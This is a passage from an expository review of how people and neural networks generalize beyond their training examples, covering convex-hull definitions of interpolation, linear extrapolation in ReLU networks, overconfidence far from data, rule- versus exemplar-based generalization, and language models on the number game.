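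People who had practiced a single speed threw at different speeds for different targets. ALM can't explain this, because it has learned only one response. EXAM normally needs two examples to calculate a slope, so Gorman and Goldstone assumed that people already knew that a target of zero requires a throw of zero. The slower targets in the first experiment are then a case of interpolation, since they lie between zero and the practiced speed. The faster targets in the second experiment lie beyond both points, and EXAM fitted people's throws better than ALM for these targets too.

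## With thousands of features, is a new input ever between the known ones?

A learner with a single feature, such as the dose of a drug, can easily tell whether a new value lies inside the trained range. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 features, because each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. Balestriero and colleagues argue that once data have more than about 100 features, a new item almost never lies in the convex hull of the training examples. If so, the guarantee that convexity gives to interpolation rarely applies to images.

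### How many examples would it take?

Their argument starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of *N* known points falls to zero if

*N* < 2^(*d*/2)/*d*.

The right-hand side is about 51 for 20 features and 11 trillion for 100. With more than about 42 features, a training set of 50,000 examples is too small.

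With this many features, a new point is unlikely to be in the hull of the known points because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, a reason that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* also gives. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume is in the outermost 0.7 percent of the radius. A new point there can be in the hull only if some known point lies at least as far out in the same direction.

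Balestriero and colleagues state the theorem with the probability rising to 1 once *N* exceeds the limit, which can't be right for a new point. The mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, who proved the original result in 1988, studied how many points it takes before at least one of them falls in the hull of the others, and every additional point is another chance for that to happen. Getting one particular new point into the hull takes far more examples. In 100 dimensions, for half of all possible new points, less than one part in 10⁹³ of the ball lies farther out in their direction. It would therefore take about 10⁹³ examples to place new points reliably in the hull, so the correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case.

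Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color images of objects) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced each image to a central patch or a coarse, blurred version, then counted how many test images were in the hull of the training images. The share in the hull fell exponentially as the number of features rose, and was negligible well before they used the full image. Restoring the rest of an image can't bring it back into the hull, because an item that is outside the hull on some of its features is also outside it on all of them.

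They then ran the pictures through ResNet-18, a network already trained on ImageNet, which describes each picture with 512 learned features. They drew 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and again counted the test images in the hull:

| Collection | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

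With 30 random mixtures of the original pixels instead, 15 percent of the CIFAR test images and 22 percent of the ImageNet test images were in the hull. Learning features therefore did not make interpolation more common for these two collections.

Scatterplots can make a point look as if it lies between others when it doesn't. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to reduce all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube is in the convex hull of the others, but many seemed to lie among the rest in the plots.

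### Inside every range but outside the hull

The verdict changes completely if interpolation means staying within the known range on each feature. Suppose a learner has *N* examples and a new item comes from the same source. On any one feature, the new item is equally likely to take each of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking, and it is outside the known range only if it comes first or last. The chance that it lies inside is therefore 1 − 2/(*N* + 1). With *d* independent features, the chance that it lies inside on all of them is

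(1 − 2/(*N* + 1))^*d*.

With three Daxes and one feature, the chance that a new item falls within the range of the known examples is one half. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 features, the chance that it falls within the range on every feature is about 0.88, although the same item is almost certainly outside the convex hull. With 3,072 features, about 8,900 examples are enough for an even chance of falling within all the ranges, whereas the formula for the ball puts the limit for the hull near 10⁴⁵⁹ examples. The ranges form a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners, and any realistic set of examples leaves almost all of them empty.

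Pixels aren't independent, and neighboring ones usually have similar values, which raises the chance further. But the range definition is too broad for pictures. Color values run from 0 to 255, so once every feature has taken both extreme values in the training set, no picture can fall outside the range, not even random noise. Every picture is then interpolation under the range definition, while nearly every picture is extrapolation under the other. Neither definition helps predict which pictures a network will get wrong.

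### How far outside are the test images?

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far each test image was from the hull by finding the weighted average of training images closest to it. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of CIFAR, was outside the hull. In CIFAR-10 the hull's diameter was 13,621, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick give the distances as 1 to 27 percent of that, with an average of 10 percent. Changing every color value in an image by 25, on the scale from 0 to 255, would move it about as far as the average distance. Two training images are typically three and a half times that distance apart.

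The point in the hull closest to a test image is a blend of surprisingly few training images, 26 in one case. Moving the test image to that point mainly changes the object in the picture and usually leaves an image so vague that a person would struggle to classify it. Moving CIFAR-10 images this way reduced a trained network's accuracy from above 90 percent to 33 percent.

The blended pictures count as interpolation because the hull includes its boundary, so by the hull definition this network did far better at extrapolation than at interpolation. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since blending may have removed whatever made the original label correct, but it still shows that a picture in the hull can be hard to classify.

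An item's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it is inside. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixel values of the test images, they ended up much farther from the hull, so ordinary test images have a good deal in common with the training set. Yousefzadeh also cites earlier work in which distances to the hulls of the ten digits, measured with 100 features, predicted the right digit for more than 98.5 percent of MNIST test images. A classifier that picks the nearest hull can therefore work well even if every new item is outside all the hulls.

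Pixel distances can also mislead. Changing the background behind a cat can move the image a long way in pixel space, though it still shows a cat. The CIFAR-10 images farthest from the hull in pixel space are mostly white or mostly black. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that in the features of a trained network, the farthest images may be those that least resemble the training images.

### Do networks succeed by extrapolating?

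Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models are extrapolating, which is true under the hull definition. They add that extrapolation needn't be avoided, since the models perform so well. Yousefzadeh similarly argues that a network's accuracy depends partly on how its boundaries between categories continue outside the hull. But the pictures that a network gets wrong are outside the hull too, so calling the task extrapolation doesn't explain why the network gets most pictures right. Balestriero and colleagues recognize this and call for definitions that better match performance.

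Yousefzadeh and Mollick try to draw a further conclusion from how far test items fall outside the hull. They compare CIFAR-10 with credit records from the company FICO, where 54 percent of the test items were outside the hull, by an average of only 1.5 percent of its diameter. Deep networks clearly beat simpler models on CIFAR-10 but not on the FICO data, so perhaps their advantage lies in extrapolating. Two data sets can't establish that, because pictures and credit records differ in many other ways, including how much structure there is for a deep network to find.

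Mathematical results provide firmer support, under strict conditions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves how quickly the error shrinks when polynomials or deep networks learn certain very smooth functions and then extrapolate. The functions must get smoother with each successive feature. Having many features can then help, because the region where extrapolation is safe is wider in the later ones. The guarantee holds for any test items inside that region, however they are distributed. A category label fits these conditions poorly because it jumps from "member" to "non-member" at the boundary, but a smooth score underlying the label might meet them.

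Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026), in *BEACONS*, prove limits on the errors of networks that solve equations from physics, even far from the training data. They can do this because they can work out from the equation how smooth the solution is, even where the network has no training data. A learner that has only labeled pictures has no such equation. Both proofs justify extrapolation using knowledge about the function, not the examples.

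### Interpolation along a curved surface

In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), François Chollet and Matthew Watson defend the opposite view, that networks succeed by interpolating. If we average the pixels of two handwritten digits, the result is usually not a digit. But we can gradually turn one digit into the other so that every image along the way looks like a digit. The digits therefore lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. Chollet and Watson think a network learns the approximate shape of this surface and interpolates between neighboring examples along it.

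In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of the world's mobile phones, which lie on the Earth's curved surface. The natural path between two of them runs along that surface. Ord uses "hyperpolation" for leaving the surface altogether, as a phone on a space station does, and notes that models tend to fail badly there. Checking whether a point is inside the convex hull of the known examples doesn't distinguish leaving the surface from moving farther along it.

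Balestriero and colleagues anticipated an appeal to curved surfaces. They placed data on a one-dimensional curve that bent through more and more dimensions. The number of examples needed to keep new points in the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. This shows that new points can fall outside the hull even when the data lie on a simple curve, but Chollet and Watson weren't arguing otherwise. A point halfway between two close neighbors on a curve can be outside the hull and still be easy to judge.

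Yousefzadeh's test of learned features comes closer to their claim. If a network flattened the surface into a few dimensions, most test images should fall in the hull there, as they did with 10 random features. But in a network trained on CIFAR-10, every test image was well outside the hull, even in the last 64 features before the output. Yousefzadeh goes too far in concluding that there is no trace of a space in which the network interpolates, because 50,000 evenly spread examples are too few to fill 64 dimensions. The result is evidence against a surface that is both flat and low-dimensional, but not against one where new items lie close to known ones.

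A network seems to do better on new inputs that are close to known ones in its learned features. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes each picture by how the network's output for it would change if each weight changed slightly. During training, the digits in the training set formed separate clusters in these features, while the digits 5 to 9, which were left out, stayed mixed together. Another network, trained on handwritten digits, was fairly accurate on printed digits 0 to 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9. Letters had low similarity to every digit.

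As with convexity, such evidence is more convincing when the features come from outside the problem, as they did in the materials tests of Li and colleagues. One test covered about 1,200 structures from only six neighboring metals, chromium to copper. When the researchers withheld one metal at a time, a simple model explained 93 percent of the variation for iron, in the middle of the row, and 87 percent for copper, at the end. It also explained 93 percent when they split the same data at random.

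Nobody has yet turned closeness in learned features into a reliable general measure. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports models that handled items from their task even though a detector flagged those items as unlike the training data. The researchers looked for a geometric relationship in the learned features that would explain this and didn't find one.

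The hull can still be useful when there are only a few well-chosen features. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) draws hulls around as many accurate predictions as possible while leaving out inaccurate ones, to mark where a model can be trusted. This is a more modest use than drawing one hull around all the training data, and it requires knowing how accurate some of the predictions were.

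### Does very broad training data remove the distinction?

Some researchers think the question becomes unimportant when a model trains on enough varied data. Gorard and colleagues write that the largest general-purpose models train on so much material that the hull includes, or nearly includes, many tasks that seem unrelated, so "mere interpolation" is enough. In *Deep Manifold Part 2*, Ma and Shi (2025) go further and claim that the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation collapses in very broad learning, but they don't measure this.

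Taken literally, the claim about the hull is implausible. By the formula for the ball, going from 50,000 examples to five billion only raises the number of features above which a new input is likely to fall outside the hull from about 42 to 77. A looser claim, that broad data contain an example similar to almost every new item, is more credible. Researchers have tested it with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from the web.

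CLIP is good at recognizing objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions, even when near-copies of the test pictures are removed from its training data. This doesn't show that it extrapolates from photographs, because the remaining data included other pictures in the same styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separates natural photographs from renditions and trains CLIP on one kind at a time. Some ability carried over between the two, but much of the original success on renditions depended on having seen renditions.

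This supports the view that broad data help by covering more cases, but it also shows why the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation still matters. A model trained only on photographs did worse on sketches, and adding sketches to the training data extended the range of images it could handle. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that models like CLIP were probably trained on most of the styles in existing tests, and argues for harder tests with material that is new to them. Without knowing what was in the training data, a researcher can't tell from a high score on sketches whether the model extended "dog" to a new style or had already seen thousands of drawn dogs.

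## What does a neural network do outside the region its data cover?

When inputs have only one feature, everyone agrees on which inputs lie beyond the training examples, so the dispute about convex hulls doesn't arise. Researchers can plot exactly what a network does beyond those examples, and for many networks the plot continues in a straight line.

### Straight pieces joined at bends

Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input *x*, the output is

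max(0, *wx* + *b*),

which is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping straight line on the other. The network adds up many such units, so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at bends. For example, max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) equals |*x*|, two straight arms that meet at 0. With several features, the pieces are flat facets. Extra layers can produce more facets, but they don't curve them, because once we know which units are active, every layer only multiplies and adds. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many pieces, so the outermost pieces go on forever.

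*Exactness at Inference* works through a network trained on *x*² between −3 and 3. Inside that range, the network joins short pieces that follow the curve closely. At *x* = 3 the curve has a height of 9 and a slope of 6. If the last piece has about the same slope, the network's output beyond 3 is roughly 9 + 6(*x* − 3), or 6*x* − 9:

| *x* | True value, *x*² | Straight continuation, 6*x* − 9 |
|---|---|---|
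| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |
| 30 | 900 | 171 |

More data from the same range doesn't help much outside it. In networks with twelve hidden units, going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mainly improved the placement of the bends. None of the points lay beyond 3, so fitting them didn't require the network to bend there. EXAM, the model of how people continue a learned relation, also extrapolates along the slope at the edge of the range.

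Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, its output must eventually become straight, but the last bend could be far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, examined what happens nearby. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation. For extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that the slope quickly approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1 over the distance.

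A bend outside the training range can still cause errors. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* describes a six-unit network that learned *y* = 2*x* + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When all the bends started at 1, the test error fell steadily. When one bend started at 2, just outside the range, its unit output 0 for every training input, so training never adjusted it. For test inputs above 2, the unit switched on and added its untrained output to the network's answer, and the test error stayed higher.

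A straight continuation is correct if the true function is a straight line and the examples determine that line. If the function is *y* = 2*x* and all the training inputs are positive, the examples may not determine the network's slope for negative inputs, because that slope can depend on units that are inactive for positive ones. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data from a region that extends in every direction from the origin. Many collections of photographs lack such coverage. If camels appear only in deserts, for instance, the training pictures don't cover the direction of a camel on grass.

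Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently, but not necessarily better. In the *x*² example, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELUs, smoothed ReLUs that are common in language models, stayed closest to the curve between −6 and 6. But its output also eventually became nearly linear, and at *x* = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the function being learned. With units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function, but a four-layer one didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

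A designer who knows part of the answer can also build it into the network. For example, an algorithm can find the length of the shortest route to a town by adding each neighboring town's distance from the start to the length of the road connecting the two towns, then taking the smallest sum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn to add, which is a linear task. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between items, could handle larger graphs and unfamiliar link lengths when designers built in the right nonlinear steps.

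### A confident label far from any example

A wrong value doesn't always mean a wrong label. Suppose an item belongs to a category if *x*² is at least 4. The straight continuation stays above 4 for every *x* beyond 3, so the network labels all those items correctly even though the error in its values keeps growing. If an item instead belongs when *x*² is at most 30, the category ends at about 5.5, but the network's line doesn't reach 30 until 6.5, so the network extends the category too far.

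Classifiers usually learn from labels instead of such values. They compute a score for each category and convert the scores into confidences. With two categories, the standard conversion is

*P*(Wug) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*D*)),

where *D* is the Wug score minus the Dax score. Suppose a network has learned from Daxes of sizes 2, 3 and 5 and Wugs of sizes 9, 10 and 11, and *D* is *x* − 7 for all the larger sizes. Its confidence in "Wug" is 88 percent at size 9 and 98 percent at size 11. At size 50 it falls short of 100 percent by less than one part in 10¹⁸. The network is more confident about an object unlike any of its examples than about the Wugs it learned from.

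With two features, the boundary is the line where the scores are equal. This line is straight in the outermost pieces, so a boundary that reaches them continues indefinitely. A network can enclose a category in a finite region, but ordinary training favors this only if there are non-members on every side.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this growth in confidence is typical. If we scale up an input without limit, in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some category approaches 100 percent. The proof requires only that no two categories' scores have the same slopes within a piece. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't prevent this growth. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows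 that adding a class for unfamiliar inputs can.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a network can be less confident far from its training examples if its scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps around those examples. The bumps fade to zero with distance, so the network's confidence in each of *K* categories approaches 1/*K*. An exemplar model with an exponential gradient falls between the two kinds of network, since its confidence stays constant beyond the last Wug.

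The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to pictures, because pixel values have a maximum and so can't be scaled up forever. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks with many input features often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs instead. They trained networks on eight collections of images and text, then tested them on different material, such as noisy photographs, or sketches for networks trained on photographs. To measure how different each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the networks' answers came to a constant.

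This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that best answer is the share of each category in the training data. Kang and colleagues traced the pattern to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs matched the weights poorly and produced weak signals, so the constants added at each layer largely determined the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs (those altered to mislead the network), and the researchers couldn't say exactly when to expect it.

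Falling back on a constant is cautious only if the training categories were about equally common. If nine in ten training pictures showed dogs, a network that fell back on the constant would call an unfamiliar object a dog with 90 percent confidence. The constant also contains no information about where a category ends.

### One wave, two sets of features

A sine wave shows how much the continuation can depend on the features. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on sin *x* between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One network received *x* itself, and an identical one received the sine and cosine of *x*. Both had an average error of 0.3 percent inside the training range. The researchers also gave the two kinds of input to TabPFN and TimesFM, which other teams had already trained on tables and time series, without changing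 the models' weights. Outside the range, the errors were:

| Model | Given *x* | Given the sine and cosine of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

These errors are percentages of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100 percent. The network that received only *x* did worse than that. One of the other network's features was the correct answer, so the comparison shows how much the choice of features matters, not that the second network learned the wave.

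The features also had to suit the true function. A polynomial with powers up to *x*⁹ differs from the sine by less than 0.01 everywhere between −π and π, but at 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0. If this polynomial had generated the data, the sine and cosine would have been the wrong features. TimesFM seems biased toward waves even without those features. When the researchers gave it data from the polynomial, its predictions still followed the sine closely.

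Aguilar and colleagues describe this as an "identifiability bias". A function is identifiable in their sense if the data determine how it continues outside the training range. When they don't, the features and the type of model select one of the possible continuations. Suppose two functions typically differ by ε inside the range, the measurements have random errors of typical size σ, and there are *n* examples. No test can then guarantee a chance of picking the right function higher than

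Φ(√*n* · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 100 examples and errors of size 0.1, the guarantee can't exceed 53 percent, barely better than a coin toss. A measurement outside the range helps far more. At *x* = 5, the sine is −0.96 and the polynomial is 0.09.

The wave experiment had no measurement errors, so in principle the examples did distinguish the two functions. The network that received only *x* still followed neither. Its failure therefore came from its own bias and not only from a lack of information.

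Even with good features, a neural network can extrapolate poorly. In another experiment, the training range was 1 to 2 and the candidate functions were *x*² and 4^(*x*−1), which agree at both ends of that range. At 10 they are 100 and 262,144. On logarithmic scales for both input and output, *x*² becomes a straight line. When trained on data from *x*² using these scales, ordinary linear regression had an average error of 3.2 percent between 2 and 10, compared with 83.3 percent for a neural network.

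For the wave, the sine and cosine of any number lie on the same circle, which the training data had already covered, so the test was interpolation in those features. The logarithms of the new inputs were still outside the trained range, so a model had to continue a straight line. Only the regression did.

### Does the network have to contain the true rule?

*Exactness at Inference* proposes that a model generalizes outside its training data only if the calculation it uses to reach an answer has the same structure as the process that generated the data. High accuracy within the training range isn't enough. The model must be able to express the process exactly ("representability"), and the data must distinguish that process from the others the model can express ("observability").

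A ReLU network can extrapolate |*x*| without limit, because it can express the function exactly and training data on both sides of 0 cover both arms. It can also express a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data that cover only three teeth don't determine the other 47. It can't extrapolate *x*² without limit, because its output is made of straight pieces and can't match a curve exactly.

A model that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can meet the criterion if it calculates them exactly. Rounding an approximate network's output to "member" or "non-member" doesn't make the network exact. The criterion also applies to relations between people or objects. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent covers every family. Some models instead learn a list of numbers for each known person and infer relations from those lists, so they can't infer relations for a new person who has no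 list.

If a model has the exact rule, distance from the data no longer matters. In a test on a wave pattern, recovering the rule settled 56.3 percent of the questions about distant points. Distance-based measures of uncertainty rated these points the most uncertain.

The criterion is convincing as a condition for being right at any distance from the data, but a network can generalize usefully without meeting it. The GELU network followed *x*² tolerably well out to 6, and a wrong value can still fall on the right side of a category's boundary. *Exactness at Inference* acknowledges that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a function that also levels off, even though the network has learned nothing about the region outside its data.

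*Into the danger zone*, by Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, gives a stronger counterexample. It proves that, for very smooth functions, the error outside the training range can shrink toward zero even if the learned function is never exactly right. The functions must be holomorphic, which means that they extend smoothly to complex numbers in a region around the training range, a much stronger condition than having no jumps or corners. The values of a holomorphic function on any short interval determine it throughout the connected region where it is holomorphic.

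The reach of the guarantee depends on where this smoothness breaks down. Suppose the training range is −1 to 1 and the function is 1/(*x* + 3), which breaks down at −3. For a test range from −ω to ω, the distance that matters is

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1).

If we fit polynomials with powers up to *n*, the error on the test range can shrink roughly as (ζ(ω)/ζ(3))ⁿ, so extrapolation can work for any ω below 3. At ω = 2, ζ(ω) is 3.73 and ζ(3) is 5.83, so each added power multiplies the error by about 0.64. But each added power can also magnify errors in the data by a factor of about 3.73. A learner with imperfect data must therefore use few powers, and its error shrinks much more slowly as it gets more examples.

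With many features, the guarantee can end well before the point where the function breaks down. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang tested a function of 32 features that first breaks down when one of them reaches −3. With training data between −1 and 1 on every feature, their theory guarantees success only up to about 1.34 in each direction. In experiments, the error kept falling even when the test range extended to 1.6 and 1.8. This suggests that the theory's condition is stricter than necessary, although results for one function can't show what happens in the worst case.

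The theorem doesn't contradict the results on ReLU networks, because its networks are built to approximate polynomials. Most of their weights can take only special values, and their design depends on how far the test range extends. The polynomial method behind the proof is also impractical to run. In experiments on functions from engineering, ordinary networks whose units level off extrapolated, but they improved more slowly with more examples outside the training range than inside it. On a model of an electrical circuit, the measured rates imply that ten times as many examples would cut the error by about 60 percent inside the training range, but by only about 35 percent when the test range was 30 percent wider.

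### Do networks extend a category by rule or by stored example?

When items have several features, the examples may also leave open which feature determines the category. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted an experimental design from psychology to examine how different systems resolve this. They illustrate it with colored shapes. Green objects are Daxes, purple objects are "Feps", and shape makes no difference. After one of three kinds of training, the learner has to label a green circle:

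| Training | Daxes | Feps | Answer by color rule | Answer by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds | purple circles | unclear, since a shape rule also fits | evenly split |
| Zero shot | green diamonds | purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamonds | purple diamonds and purple circles | Dax | roughly evenly split |

The cue-conflict condition shows which feature a system learns more easily. Comparing the other two conditions shows how it uses the features. For a rule learner, the purple circles confirm that shape is irrelevant, so its answer doesn't change. For an exemplar learner, the purple circles are Feps that resemble the green circle, so it becomes more likely to call the green circle a Fep.

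Suppose each mismatched feature cuts similarity to a third of its value, and half of the examples are Daxes. An exemplar model then classifies the green circle as a Dax 75 percent of the time after zero-shot training and 60 percent of the time after partial exposure. The researchers measure exemplar-based generalization by this kind of drop in accuracy.

The first tests used simple systems on points in a plane. Linear models followed the rule and showed no drop. Adding a feature that combined the two original ones produced a drop, but penalizing the model for using extra features removed it. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to known points, showed a large drop, especially when similarity faded quickly with distance. Small ReLU networks fell in between, and larger ones tended to show a bigger drop, up to a certain size.

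The drop was larger for text. A small recurrent network, which processes a review word by word, learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. On the combination of sentiment and "film" left out of training, accuracy was 84 percent in the zero-shot condition and 30 percent after partial exposure. The drop was partly because the word was easier to learn than the sentiment. In the cue-conflict condition, where either could explain the labels, the network mostly relied on the word, and its accuracy was only 20 percent.

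Dasgupta and colleagues made a fairer comparison with photographs of celebrities, using pairs of features that were about equally easy to learn. Accuracy still dropped for those pairs, and the drop was similar in networks of 10 to 34 layers. In one case, a network trained to recognize men was tested on pictures of blond men. It was right about 60 percent of the time when its training included pictures of blond women, and 75 percent when the researchers removed those pictures. A correlation between the features doesn't explain the drop, because it was mostly absent with other training sets that had the same correlation.

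Removing correct examples would not help a learner that had found the rule, so these results suggest that the networks relied partly on resemblance. The results don't show that the networks stored individual pictures.

In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that gradient descent, the usual training method, produces models whose predictions are weighted sums over the training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends this result to the versions of gradient descent that engineers use in practice. How much a training example influences the prediction for a new item depends on the network's errors on that example during training and on how similarly the network's outputs for the two respond to changes in each weight.

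The formula also covers the linear models that followed the rule, although it looks like an exemplar model. In a model with the output *wx*, the similarity between items *x* and *x*ₙ is their product, *x* · *x*ₙ, so a training example of size 5 has ten times as much influence on an item of size 50 as on another item of size 5. In an exemplar model, its influence would fade with distance. Writing a network's predictions as a sum over examples therefore doesn't show that it generalizes by resemblance.

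The same 2026 study's tests of digit classifiers are more direct evidence. The classifier that had trouble with printed digits had learned all ten digits from handwriting and only had to extend them to print. It tended to be more accurate on the printed digits that were more similar to the handwritten ones by the measure above. Resemblance didn't always help, though. For the network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, even the 7s formed no group of their own, although they look somewhat like 1s. The study used only ten printed pictures of each digit, so one misread picture changes that digit's accuracy by ten percentage points.

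## How far do language models extend a concept, a fact or a trained behavior?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Words have no obvious positions on a line, so researchers can't plot a language model's behavior beyond its examples as they did for *x*². Instead, they teach the model something small and check which other answers change. Examples in a prompt can suggest a concept without changing the network. Training text changes the network's weights, and a fact about one thing may then affect its answers about similar things. Developers also fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on small sets of examples, and they usually want the new behavior to carry over to situations the examples leave out.

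### One number in the number game

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of one to four numbers to OpenAI's o1-mini. For each set, they asked the model ten times about every number from 1 to 100 and compared its answers with those of at least nine people.

Given one number, such as 15 or 43, o1-mini accepted little besides that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule with it, such as other multiples of 5. Given three numbers, both o1-mini and people mostly followed rules. With four numbers, o1-mini's answers were about as close to Tenenbaum's Bayesian model as people's were.

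Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version came closest to each set of answers. The table shows the average divergence, which is 0 for identical answers and can't exceed 1:

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Preference for rules adjusted to fit the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
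| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version may explain why o1-mini was so cautious. A learner that uses only likelihood picks the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. After seeing only 15, it picks the range from 15 to 15, so it doesn't generalize to any other number. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, it generalizes to all multiples of ten, because that hypothesis has 10 members and the range from 10 to 80 has 71.

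Removing the size principle slightly improved the fit to people's judgments. This agrees with the earlier finding that most people treat only some examples as random draws from the category. But adjusting the preference for rules while keeping the size principle improved the fit more, and Bazigaran and Sohn didn't try both changes together. The comparison therefore can't show whether people use the size principle.

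o1-mini dates from 2024, and newer models can behave quite differently. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released up to April 2026. In one item from the number game, people and models saw the examples 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the program was likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

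The models may not have gone too far. If the concept is "odd numbers", 41 belongs. If it is an unbroken range, the interval formula used earlier for hormone levels gives 41 a probability of (24/26)², or 0.85. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of numbers in the teens and thirties, which would exclude 41. They chose this item because people and models disagreed strongly about it, so it is weak evidence of how the models do in general, and it doesn't show how they would respond to a single number.

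People's answers may also look more graded than they are, because each average combines several people. If half of them accept only multiples of 5 after seeing 15 and the other half accept only nearby numbers, the average shows a pattern that no individual followed. Repeated runs of one model vary less than people do. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the experiments, runs of GPT-5.2 varied 72 percent as much as people did, and runs of Claude Opus only 10 percent as much.

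### What the Bayesian model misses about people

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a small network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model on 100,000 invented games, then fine-tuned it on the same human answers for 178 of the 255 sets. On 51 sets not used in training, its predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network that skipped the imitation stage and learned only from the human answers.

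One of the new sets was 66 and 78. Up to 100 there are 16 multiples of six and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favors "multiples of six" by almost 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gave that rule a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. Answers from people and the hybrid network fitted "even numbers" much better, with a probability of 0.46 for the network. People seem to prefer a familiar, larger category to a smaller one that takes arithmetic to notice.

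When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for each of the 5,084 hypotheses, the correlation rose only to 0.67, although a different prior could in principle produce this preference. Letting each hypothesis also have its own probabilities for producing examples raised it to 0.78. This suggests that the assumption of equally likely members is a large part of the problem, although the second version had about 100 times as many adjustable values. The hybrid network had learned only this game, so it isn't a language model. But its success shows that a network can learn to generalize from one or two numbers much as people do if its training rewards that.

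Ordinary language models can also extend familiar concepts from a few examples. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave small models lists of four words from a category, such as birds, prime numbers or good personal qualities. The lists raised the probability the models assigned to other members of the category much more than the probability they assigned to non-members.

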